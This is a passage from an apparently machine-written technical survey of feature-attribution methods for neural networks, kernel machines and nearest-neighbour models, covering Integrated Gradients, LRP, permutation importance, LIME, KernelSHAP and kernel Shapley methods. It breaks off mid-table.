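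Their package uses zeros as the default reference for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. In this dataset's scaled units, a temperature of zero is about −8°C. 8.18°C is warm by comparison, so the same temperature would probably count as a reason for more rentals. A user who accepted the default could easily conclude that the weather that day was good for cycling.

Averaging over real cases avoids this problem, but it takes longer, and Koenen and Wright note that it requires an informative set of reference cases.

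### Networks with known answers

When an attribution method highlights an unexpected feature, the method may be wrong, or the network may really be using that feature. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by setting networks' weights by hand. Each of its 14 networks detects one motif, a specific arrangement of atoms, in a molecule. The networks treat atoms as nodes and pass signals between bonded atoms. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules.

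A good explanation should give the atoms in the motif higher scores than the other atoms. Matuszek and colleagues measured this on up to 10,000 molecules per motif (100 for the slow Shapley method), using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tried two versions of the final step that turns the atoms' activations into an output. One takes a maximum, and the other is built from the function in the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − p), so its output never exceeds 1.

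| Method | Maximum | Saturating output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |

The saturating output makes both simple gradient methods no better than guessing, although the networks detect the same motifs as before. Integrated Gradients improves, partly because the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy of a motif when a molecule contains several.

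The remaining errors of Integrated Gradients come from its path. The path starts at an input of all zeros, so halfway along it every atom is at half strength, which never happens in a real molecule. For one motif, Integrated Gradients ranked some atoms wrongly in about 15% of molecules. In one of these, a nitrogen atom had a carbon neighbour that was not part of the motif. The network detects the motif with or without this carbon, because it has separate units for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours. But when all the atoms are at about 97% strength, a small increase in the extra carbon's strength raises the output. As a result, Integrated Gradients assigns the carbon a higher attribution than two atoms that belong to the motif.

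Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to exploit this weakness. They took a motif for which Integrated Gradients had been perfect and inserted four layers that only pass signals along and pick up irrelevant input from neighbouring atoms. The predictions for real molecules did not change, but Integrated Gradients now ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules. Its average score was still 0.97. This is consistent with implementation invariance, which applies to networks that agree on every possible input. These two differ on fractions of atoms.

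Another of their networks uses a more common architecture and checks for fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 on it and did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules. One reason is that the network represents oxygen by a list of zeros, which is the same as the reference. Integrated Gradients only gives credit for differences from the reference, so the oxygen atom gets none, even though the network's output depends on it.

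The benchmark shows that these failures can happen, and how, but they may be more or less common in trained networks. Matuszek and colleagues strongly caution against using it as a leaderboard. It also tests only the order of the scores, so a method could get a perfect result with scores of the wrong size.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Before researchers had networks for which the correct explanation was known, they looked for tests that any sensible explanation should pass. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compared the pixel scores before and after. If the scores hardly change when the network loses everything it has learned, they cannot explain what it learned.

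The plain gradient passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, failed because its images hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised. Those images also looked much like the output of an edge detector. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave less clear results. Their images still showed the object's outline, which is expected because both methods multiply by the pixel values.

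In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf explained some of the failures mathematically. Propagation rules that keep only positive contributions multiply many matrices with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a single fixed pattern. The later layers, where the network decides between classes, then affect only the strength of that pattern. Several LRP rules had this problem, but DeepLIFT did not.

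Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the test's results depend on the task as well as the method. In 2023 Binder and colleagues pointed out that random scores pass easily because they change completely every time. They also showed that a unit with a large activation will probably still contribute strongly to the output after the layers above it are randomised. A correct explanation should therefore somewhat resemble the original. The test is good at exposing methods that ignore the upper layers, but passing it is weak evidence that the scores are right.

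Tests of whether attribution scores are stable are as hard to interpret for neural networks as for nearest-neighbour models, because the network itself may react to small changes in the input. In an example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), adding random noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and raising the limit to 0.06 increased this to 85%. Kiourti and colleagues therefore propose comparing scores only between similar inputs that also get similar outputs.

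### Relevance propagation in transformers

The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, creates new difficulties for these rules. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and updates each token with a weighted average of information from the others. It computes the weights in this average, called attention weights, from the tokens, whereas an ordinary layer's weights are fixed after training. A transformer therefore multiplies one function of the input by another.

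Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give an output of 2. Gradient × input gives each factor a score of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the scores add up to 4, twice the output. Transformers also normalise their signals, which causes the opposite error. If a step divides the pair (3, 4) by its length, 5, the first output is 0.6. Multiplying both inputs by the same positive number would leave this output unchanged, and for any function with that property the gradient × input scores add up to zero. Here they are 0.384 and −0.384.

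*XAI for Transformers* (Ali and colleagues, 2022) solves both problems by treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants during the backward pass. The value v then gets the whole 2, and the normalisation step gives 0.6 to the first input and nothing to the second. The scores now add up, but the tokens get no credit for their effect on the attention weights. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the relevance of a product equally, so a and v get 1 each, and adds a rule for passing relevance back through the attention weights. In tests on large language models and an image transformer, AttnLRP's rankings of the inputs did better than those of competing methods, judged by how the output changed as inputs were removed in ranked order.

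The equal split is the same convention that the Shapley value uses for a product, and it is just as arbitrary. Attribution also depends on what counts as an input. A transformer receives each token's position as well as its identity. *Revisiting LRP*, a 2025 paper by Bakish and colleagues, observes that earlier methods left out the relevance that flows to the positions, and proposes scoring pairs of token and position.

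### When the network works with concepts

Even a correct score can be hard to interpret if the effect of one input depends on another. An example is the small sentiment model f = g(1 − 2n), where g is 1 if a review contains "good" and n is 1 if it contains "not". The output is 1 for "good" and −1 for "not good". With an empty review as the reference, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both score the words in "not good" as 0 for "good" and −1 for "not".

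The model responds to the phrase "not good", and the two numbers describe how a rule divided the phrase's effect between its words. They don't show that the model ignores "good" or treats "not" as a negative word. "Not" alone has no effect on the output, and in a matching model for "not bad" it would score +1.

Song and Li note that a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph, so in theory every pixel is relevant to a network that recognises dogs. A global score for a single pixel would mean very little, whereas one for blood pressure can be quite informative. Local scores are more useful, because the bright pixels in a map of them may together outline the dog's ear. But the viewer has to recognise the ear, and the map would be the same whether the network responded to the ear's shape, its texture or its contrast with the background.

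An alternative is to score the hidden units instead of the inputs. DeepLIFT and LRP already compute a value for every unit on the way back to the inputs. In the networks built by Matuszek and colleagues, each unit has a known meaning, such as "nitrogen bonded to at least three carbons", and a score for that unit would describe the network's computation better than separate scores for four atoms. In a trained network, someone first has to find out what each unit responds to, and a unit may respond to several unrelated things.

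## What can be learned by querying the model from outside?

Some post-hoc attribution methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works for a nearest-neighbour classifier, an RBF kernel machine and a neural network. But the scores depend heavily on how the analyst changes the inputs and which output they record.

### Shuffling a column or removing it

Permutation importance gives global scores. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, treat it as a tool for any model. It has three steps:

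1. Measure the model's average error on a set of labelled cases.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each case gets another case's value for that feature and keeps its own values for the rest.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled cases and measure the error again.

A feature's score is the increase in error when its values are permuted. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected score under squared error is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. A feature with a coefficient of 3 therefore scores nine times as high as an equally variable one with a coefficient of 1.

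Removal with retraining also gives global scores. The analyst deletes a column, trains a new model on the remaining ones and measures how much accuracy drops. The deleted feature needs no replacement values, because the new model never had it. But the new model can rely more on other features, so the score describes the feature's value to the training procedure and not its role in the original model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a more thorough version that retrains on every subset of the features and combines the results with the Shapley formula. With 15 features, there are 32,768 subsets.

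### Scoring one prediction

Occlusion replaces one feature of a single input with its reference value and records how far the output falls. In an image, it might cover one patch with grey.

LIME changes many features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it as fitting a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of one input:

1. Switch off random sets of components, such as words in a text or patches of an image.
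2. Run the model on each altered input.
3. Weight each result by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Choose a small number of components with the lasso, then fit a linear model to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the scores.

For tables of numbers, the software draws new feature values at random instead of switching features off.

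Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on an RBF support vector machine that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but for one post LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. They could not have learned this from the classifier's coefficients. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

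KernelSHAP also fits a linear model to altered inputs, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. It finds the φ's that minimise

Σ over sets S of w(S) × (φ₀ + Σ over j in S of φⱼ − v(S))²

w(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|))

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the scores to satisfy completeness. To get v(S), the usual program applies the interventional rule to a sample of background cases.

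LIME's weights do not guarantee completeness. For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with zeros as the reference, KernelSHAP gives each feature 1/3. If LIME weights all eight on–off combinations equally, it gives each feature 1/4, so the scores add up to 0.75 although the output changed by 1.

With many features, KernelSHAP has to sample the sets. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that each sampled set helps to estimate every feature's score, which makes good use of the model calls. The number of calls is still large. The table gives rough costs for a dataset the size of the chronic-stress study, with 64 features and 550 people:

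| Method | What replaces a missing feature | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, 10 shuffles | Another case's value | 352,000 predictions in total |
| Removal with retraining | Nothing | 64 new models |
| Occlusion | The reference value | 65 predictions per explained case |
| LIME | A blank or a random value | 5,000 predictions per explained case |
| KernelSHAP | Values from background cases | 60,000 predictions per explained case |

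The KernelSHAP figure is based on 1,500 sets and 40 background cases. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used these settings for a random forest, and each explanation took about 2.5 seconds. The time also depends on the model being explained. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME with 5,000 samples, an explanation took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees but about ten minutes for an image-recognition network.

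### Which output to record

The predicted class is often a poor choice of output to explain, even though it is a classifier's most obvious one. For example, a nearest-neighbour model with k = 1, a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (3, 1) predicts positive at (0, 0) and negative at the reference point (1, −1). Replacing only feature 1 gives (1, 0) and replacing only feature 2 gives (0, −1), and the model predicts positive at both points. Occlusion therefore scores both features zero, although replacing both reverses the prediction.

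The RBF machine trained on the same two examples has the same boundary, so its predicted classes have the same problem. Other outputs give different scores:

| Output | Occlusion scores for features 1 and 2 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class, either model | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Difference in squared distances, nearest neighbour | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| f, RBF machine with γ = 0.2 | 0.24 and 0.27 | 0.20 and 0.23 |

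Shapley values show that both features matter, because they include the case where both features change together. But Shapley values computed from the predicted class alone can't show that feature 1 contributes twice as much to the margin as feature 2. With the RBF machine's f, feature 2 ranks slightly higher, because f also depends on how close the input is to the support vectors.

Nearest-neighbour software doesn't normally return the difference in distances, but it can return the share of neighbours in each class. Suppose k = 5 and shuffling a feature changes a correct vote from 5–0 to 3–2. The predicted class stays the same, so the change has no effect on permutation importance based on accuracy. But the correct class's share falls from 1 to 0.6, which adds 0.16 to the squared error, so permutation importance based on squared error does reflect the change. Shares still move in steps of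 1/k, and with k = 1 they give no more information than the predicted class.

Having many features makes the problem worse. After standardisation, each of 64 features contributes about 1/64 of the average squared distance, so shuffling one may leave most of the neighbours unchanged. All 64 could score close to zero even if the model classifies well. Shuffling related features as a group has a larger effect.

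LIME can work even when the model returns only predicted classes, provided that its samples fall on both sides of the boundary. If the samples follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both features, the fitted slopes for the two-example model are in the ratio −2 to 1 on average, which matches the boundary. But with a spread of 0.3 around (0, 0), fewer than one of 5,000 samples lands on the negative side on average, and the scores are close to zero.

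For neural networks, the log odds can be more informative than the probability. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible, but it lowers the log odds from 6.9 to 4.6.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Like the interventional rule, shuffling one column ignores its relationship to the others. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model uses sex and pregnancy status, permutation importance tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give another example, retired children, in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

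Hooker and Mentch show how this distorts rankings. They simulated 2,000 cases in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, a random forest, a neural network and a linear model all ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2, while the linear model still ranked the features correctly.

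The data contained almost no cases with a high value of feature 1 and a low value of feature 2, so training did little to determine the outputs there. The linear model extended the pattern correctly because the true relationship was linear. Far from the data, an RBF machine's output returns to its constant b, and a nearest-neighbour model still finds k neighbours, however distant. A permutation score for either model may partly measure this behaviour.

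Borgonovo and colleagues propose a restricted shuffle. They use ranks to convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict the feature from all the others, and shuffle only the prediction errors. They add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale. For example, a tall person's weight would change to roughly that of another tall person. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. They also propose moving each value only within a narrow interval, so the altered case stays close to a real one.

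One remedy Hooker and Mentch recommend is to remove a feature and retrain the model. They also describe shuffling the feature's column and then retraining, which keeps the number of features the same. Either way, the analyst tests the new model only on real combinations of features.

### Credit hidden by a substitute

An ordinary shuffle tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated features, but a restricted shuffle or a retrained model tends to hide it, because these methods measure only what a feature adds to the others. If two columns are copies of each other, deleting either one does not reduce accuracy, so both score zero even if they are the only useful columns in the data.

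Deleting the two columns together would show their joint value. Retraining the model on every subset of columns and applying the Shapley formula would split that value equally between them, but this usually takes too much computation.

When two features are copies of each other, a model that uses only one can predict as well as a model that uses only the other, so a feature may be important to one good model and unimportant to another. Fisher and colleagues therefore report the range of a feature's permutation scores across all the well-performing models of a given type. If even the lowest score is well above zero, every good model of that type relies on the feature.

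### Different scores from the same model

KernelSHAP and LIME draw random samples, so running them again changes the scores. Patel measured this on a random forest that predicted from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. Over repeated runs on the same 120 people, LIME's scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP's. The comparison somewhat favours KernelSHAP, which used 60,000 predictions per explanation while LIME used 5,000.

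Variation between runs can look like a real finding. Patel tested six ways of grouping ages into bands, each time rounding every person's age to the middle of its band and checking whether the score for age changed. KernelSHAP's score changed by more than it varied between runs in all six cases, but LIME's did so in only two. Without the repeated runs, LIME's other four changes could have been mistaken for effects of rounding.

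Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable but does not reduce its error. Averaging over several runs does, and reporting the spread across runs shows how much error remains. With 12 features there are only 4,096 subsets of features, so KernelSHAP could also evaluate them all and remove the sampling error for a given background sample, but this is impossible in practice with 64 features.

### Scores from stored predictions

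DFAX avoids both random samples and artificial inputs. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, argue that explanations should use only real data, because a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is irrelevant to its normal work. DFAX gives local scores. It needs one stored prediction for each case in a dataset and never queries the model again. In its standard form, the score of feature s for an input x is

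average of exp(−γ(x_s − z_s)²) over cases z with the same predicted class − the same average over all other cases

DFAX gives a feature a high score if x's value for it is common among cases with the same prediction as x and rare among the rest. It scores each feature separately, so it never treats any as missing.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets with various classifiers, including two RBF support vector machines and two neural networks. They replaced features with random numbers, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the average predicted probability of the original class as they did so. A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly. The average was 0.32 for DFAX, 0.46 for the best competitor, 0.52 for SHAP and 0.57 for a random order. They also ran the test in reverse, restoring the highest-scoring features first, so a higher average was better. DFAX averaged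 0.77 and SHAP averaged 0.55, which was below the 0.58 for a random order.

The comparison probably understates what SHAP can do. On a dataset of rice grains, SHAP did slightly worse than a random order in the reverse test, even though the classifier was a logistic regression with only seven features. In that model, SHAP's scores on the log-odds scale are the average changes that this kind of replacement produces, so they should do clearly better than chance.

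DFAX's formula also gives both features a score of zero in the exclusive-or problem, even though the prediction depends on both, because each feature has the same distribution in both predicted classes. Like the conditional rule, DFAX can also credit a feature that the model ignores. It describes which values occur with a prediction, and this need not match what the model computes.

### When methods disagree

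For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but not about the exact scores.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used records of 4,937 criminal defendants (seven features each), 1,000 loan applications (20 features each), news articles and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to deep networks, but did not include nearest neighbours or a support vector machine.

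For the neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some cases. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Sarpong and Commey give a single median for this comparison, which doesn't show how much the results varied.

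Some of the disagreement was inevitable because the methods answer different questions. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (2, 1) and gradient × input is (2, 10), so the two methods rank the features in opposite orders, and both are correct. Two methods can also agree because they share a fault, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) warns that agreement cannot establish that either method is faithful to the model.

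Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses in a follow-up survey, from 12 of only 14 people, came from practitioners who used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them.

Later studies kept the explanation method fixed and changed the model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of them, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed for models of the same type but often differed between trees and linear models. But models that predict the same class can still compute different functions, for instance if only one uses an interaction, and their SHAP scores should then differ.

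Feature attributions sometimes agree across models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined 27 models of wine quality, from two families, that were about equally accurate. LIME ranked the same feature first for all of them in practically every test case. SHAP's results varied more between models, so part of the agreement under LIME may come from its simple linear fits.

### Two comparisons from medicine

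Silva and Sebastião (2023), in *Using the Electrocardiogram for Pain Classification under Emotional Contexts*, trained eight models to detect pain from heart recordings of 36 people who held a forearm in cold water. They read coefficients from two linear models, took impurity scores from three tree-based ones, and used permutation importance for a nearest-neighbour model and two support vector machines. They then rescaled each model's scores by

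(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

so that every list ran from 0 to 1, and used the lists to identify the most relevant features across all models.

The scores share a scale but aren't comparable between models, because the top feature in each list gets a 1 whether shuffling it lowered accuracy by 30 points or by a tenth of a point. The nearest-neighbour model's top feature got a 1 even though the model was right only 63% of the time on people it had not trained on. Always answering "no pain" would probably have been right more than 70% of the time.

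The formula also mishandles negative coefficients. If a linear model has coefficients of −3, 0.1 and 2, the rescaled scores are 0, 0.62 and 1, so the most influential feature gets the lowest score. Taking absolute values first would prevent this, but Silva and Sebastião don't mention doing so.

The paper suggests that one linear model may have performed poorly because it gave more importance to features such as the average gap between heartbeats. The forest gave a high score to the number of heartbeats in each 20-second window. Both features measure heart rate, so the two models may have been using much the same information.

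Li, Harshfield and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting incident dementia in cerebral small vessel disease*, predicted which of 750 patients would develop dementia within three years. They ranked 15 features by coefficient size for logistic regression. For their RBF support vector machine, they removed one feature at a time and measured how much ROC-AUC fell, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Overall cognitive ability ranked first in every model, but the rankings of the other features varied more.

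Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring methods. Removing a feature understates its importance when another feature can make up for the loss, and this probably happened here. Brain-scan features improved most models that otherwise had only demographic data, but added nothing once the models also had cognitive test results. A scan feature could therefore score close to zero by removal and still have a sizeable coefficient in the regression.

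The losses are also hard to measure precisely. Only 48 patients developed dementia, or about ten in each of the five test groups. The logistic regression had a ROC-AUC of 0.860, with a spread of 0.065 between groups, so a loss of 0.01 from removing a feature could easily be chance. Removing features from the logistic regression as well, with the same test groups, would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the models.

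## Can feature scores be computed from the structure of a kernel machine or a nearest-neighbour model?

Permutation importance, LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's outputs. Someone who has trained an RBF support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour model also has the stored examples, the distance formula and any coefficients. Researchers have used these to score features by fitting a separate scale to each feature, computing exact Shapley values from the kernel, or rewriting the model as a neural network that is easier to explain.

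### One scale per feature

The usual RBF kernel has a single γ for all features. A common variant gives each feature its own:

k(x, u) = exp(−Σⱼ γⱼ(xⱼ − uⱼ)²)

Training fits one γⱼ for each feature, using the labels. Users of Gaussian processes, a family of kernel methods, call this automatic relevance determination. They usually report length-scales, which get larger as γⱼ gets smaller.

If γⱼ is zero, feature j has no effect on any similarity, so the model ignores it. Otherwise, γⱼ measures how quickly similarity falls as the feature changes, not how much the feature changes the output. Suppose the true relationship is 10x₁ + sin(5x₂), with both features between −1 and 1. Feature 1 can change the output by 20 and feature 2 by only 2. But a small γ₁ is enough to fit the straight line, since an RBF machine with a small γ is nearly linear, while γ₂ has to be larger to fit the sine wave. Ranking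 the features by γ would therefore probably put feature 2 first.

These scales also don't show the direction of a feature's effect. Neither do the weights in nearest-neighbour models with learned distances, which multiply each squared difference by a weight fitted to the labels. Suppose that training the model with a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (3, 1) gives feature 1 a weight of 1 and feature 2 a weight of 3. At the input (0, 0), feature 2 opposes the positive class by 3 × 3 = 9. At (0, 3), it favours the positive class by 9. The weight is the same in both cases, but the direction depends on where the input lies relative to the stored examples.

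*RKHS-SHAP* (Chau, Hu and colleagues, 2021) lists three other shortcomings of length-scales. Length-scales give only global scores, analysts often choose them from a preset list of candidate values, and they are hard to compare across types of data, such as a yes/no answer and a blood pressure.

### Learning the scales from slopes

The recursive feature machine sets the scales from the slopes of the trained model. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, describe the procedure:

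1. Train a kernel machine with the ordinary distance.
2. Compute the gradient of its output at every training case. For each pair of features, multiply their two slopes and average the product over the cases. This gives a matrix M with one row and one column per feature.
3. Replace the squared distance between x and z with (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), train again, and repeat.

The diagonal of M holds each feature's average squared slope, which serves as its importance score. For example, if the first machine has learned f = 2x₁ − x₂, its gradient is (2, −1) everywhere. The diagonal entries are 4 and 1, and the off-diagonal entry is −2. If two cases differ by a in feature 1 and b in feature 2, the new squared distance between them is

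4a² − 4ab + b² = (2a − b)²

The next machine therefore treats any two cases with the same value of 2x₁ − x₂ as identical, which is what the first machine's output implies. The negative off-diagonal entry shows that the two features move the output in opposite directions, but not which one raises it, because −2x₁ + x₂ gives the same matrix.

For 10x₁ + sin(5x₂), the average squared slopes are 100 and about 12, so feature 1 now ranks first. But the score can still overrate small, rapid ripples. For x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂), the averages are 1 and about 12.5, although feature 2 never changes the output by more than 0.2. Rescaling a feature also changes its score, so features need a common scale before their scores can be compared.

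Learning the matrix also improves predictions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that the recursive feature machine averaged 85.4% accuracy on 121 classification datasets, compared with 83.8% for the same type of kernel without learned features. A random forest averaged 82.0%, and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel averaged 81.8%.

They also suggest that neural networks learn features in a similar way. If W is the matrix of a network's first-layer weights, each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of one feature's squared weights. In networks trained on the same 121 datasets, the matrices WᵀW and M had a median correlation above 0.85. First-layer weights may therefore be a better guide in practice than the worst cases suggest. However, the correlation is a result of training, and rescaling a ReLU unit's weights would still change WᵀW without changing any prediction.

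In one experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the average squared slopes as an explanation. A network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces was 90.8% accurate, but the highest-scoring pixels were around the eyes. When they replaced the lips in every test image with the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.7%. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.2%, to slightly better than guessing.

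The procedure needs informative slopes. A nearest-neighbour vote has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so M would contain only zeros, and a decision tree has the same problem. Radhakrishnan and colleagues nevertheless present the procedure as suitable for any machine learning model.

### xRFM

A single matrix can hide which features matter for which cases. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the output depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. One recursive feature machine would mark all seven features as relevant without separating the two cases.

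xRFM first divides the data with a tree and then trains a separate machine in each leaf. To make a split, it trains a quick model on a sample, finds the direction in which that model's output varies most, and cuts the data at the median along it. In the example, the first cut is on x₀, and the two sides then learn different matrices. Beaglehole and colleagues report the lowest overall error among 32 methods on the 100 regression datasets in the TALENT benchmark, and third place on its 200 classification datasets. Kernel machines with built-in feature scores can therefore be among the most accurate methods for tables of data.

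Leaves typically hold up to 60,000 cases, so a dataset like the chronic-stress survey, with 550 people, would get one leaf and one matrix. The California house-price data that Beaglehole and colleagues use as an illustration also got one leaf and one matrix. Longitude had the highest score, which they find consistent with homes near the coast being more expensive. In data on taxi tips, which filled several leaves, the pickup location was important in one leaf and less so in another.

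These examples show that the scores are plausible, but nobody knows the correct ranking for house prices. Beaglehole and colleagues say that the scores still need to be compared with Shapley values and other importance scores.

### Exact Shapley values for a kernel machine

Shapley values have a direction and can differ between predictions, so they avoid two of the limits of a learned scale. In 2021, Chau and colleagues knew of no Shapley method designed for explaining single predictions of kernel machines. (KernelSHAP is not one, despite its name, which refers to the way it weights sets of features.) Their method, RKHS-SHAP, uses the fact that many kernels are products with one factor per feature. For the RBF kernel,

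exp(−γ‖x − u‖²) = exp(−γ(x₁ − u₁)²) × exp(−γ(x₂ − u₂)²) × …

For the interventional rule, KernelSHAP averages the model's outputs over many background cases. RKHS-SHAP instead averages the kernel factors, replacing each support vector's factors for the missing features with its average similarity to the data on those features. Both methods give the same result. In a test with known Shapley values, they were equally accurate, but RKHS-SHAP was much faster.

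RKHS-SHAP can also estimate the conditional rule by using a kernel regression to predict the missing factors from the known features. On data with a curved, banana-shaped distribution, its scores were closer to the true values than those of a method that assumed a normal distribution. But with either rule, it calculates the scores as KernelSHAP does, by fitting a regression to a sample of feature sets, so the sampling error remains.

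Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, remove this error with a method called PKeX-Shapley. They change the rule for missing features: removing a feature sets its kernel factor to 1. If cᵢ is the coefficient of support vector uᵢ with its sign included, the value function is

v(S) = Σᵢ cᵢ × (the product of kⱼ(xⱼ, uᵢⱼ) over the features j in S)

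Consider a single support vector with a coefficient of 1, and an input whose similarity to it is 0.5 on feature 1 and 0.8 on feature 2:

| Known features | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Feature 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

Feature 1 changes the value by −0.5 if it becomes known first and by −0.4 if it becomes known second, so its score is the average, −0.45. Feature 2 changes the value by −0.2 if first and −0.1 if second, so its score is −0.15. The scores add up to −0.6, which is 0.4 − 1.

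For a full machine, the method does this for every support vector, multiplies each result by that vector's coefficient and adds up the products. In a support vector classifier the coefficients sum to zero, so when no feature is known only the intercept b is left, and the scores add up to f(x) − b. The two-example RBF machine with γ = 0.2 has coefficients of 1.58 and −1.58 and an intercept of zero. At (0, 0), the scores are 0.99 for feature 1 and −0.63 for feature 2, which add up to the output, 0.37. The signs match those in the nearest-neighbour comparison, where the features contributed 8 and −3. The slopes at this point, −0.02 and 0.38, suggested that feature 1 hardly mattered.

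### How the method avoids listing every set

With 64 features, the Shapley formula has more than 10¹⁹ sets. PKeX-Shapley avoids listing them as TreeSHAP does, with one total per set size. For each support vector, these totals are the coefficients of the product

(1 + k₁s)(1 + k₂s) … (1 + k_d s)

The score of feature j needs the same product without feature j's bracket. Mohammadi and colleagues store the running products from the left and from the right, then combine the part before j with the part after it. Computing all d scores this way takes a number of steps proportional to d²n, where n is the number of stored examples. For the chronic-stress data, d²n is about 2.3 million even if all 550 people are support vectors.

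Some fast versions of TreeSHAP recover the totals by evaluating the polynomial at several points. This works when a path has perhaps 15 features, but here the polynomial involves every feature in the model. When Mohammadi and colleagues tried two such approaches with 50 features, the sum of the scores was off by about 0.01 with one and by more than 10 billion with the other. With the stored products, the sum was accurate to 12 decimal places. Their method took 2.65 seconds per explanation with 1,000 features and a few hundred training cases.

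They also measured how much error sampling causes when the value function stays the same. With 10 features, 200 sampled sets brought the total relative error down to about 0.005. With 50 features, the error was above 9 with 200 sets and still above 1 with 10,000. These figures add up the relative errors of all the features, so an error of 9 across 50 features averages about 18% per feature, which is large enough to reverse the order of features with similar scores.

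### The meaning of a factor of 1

Mohammadi and colleagues consider this removal rule natural because multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and they point out that it needs no background data. But a kernel factor of 1 also means a perfect match, so the rule treats a missing feature as if it matched every training example exactly, including examples that have different values for it.

When a feature is missing, an input can match several support vectors at once in a way no real input can. Suppose a machine has two positive support vectors, each with a coefficient of 1, that have the same value on feature 1 but values of −10 and 10 on feature 2. With γ = 0.2, a real input can be close to only one of them, so their combined contribution never exceeds about 1. If feature 2 is missing, both count as perfect matches on that feature, and their combined contribution can reach 2.

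The choice of rule can change the sign of a score. In the example with factors of 0.5 and 0.8, suppose that the average person's similarity to the support vector is 0.6 on each feature, and that the features are independent. The interventional rule replaces a missing factor with 0.6 instead of 1:

| Removal rule | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
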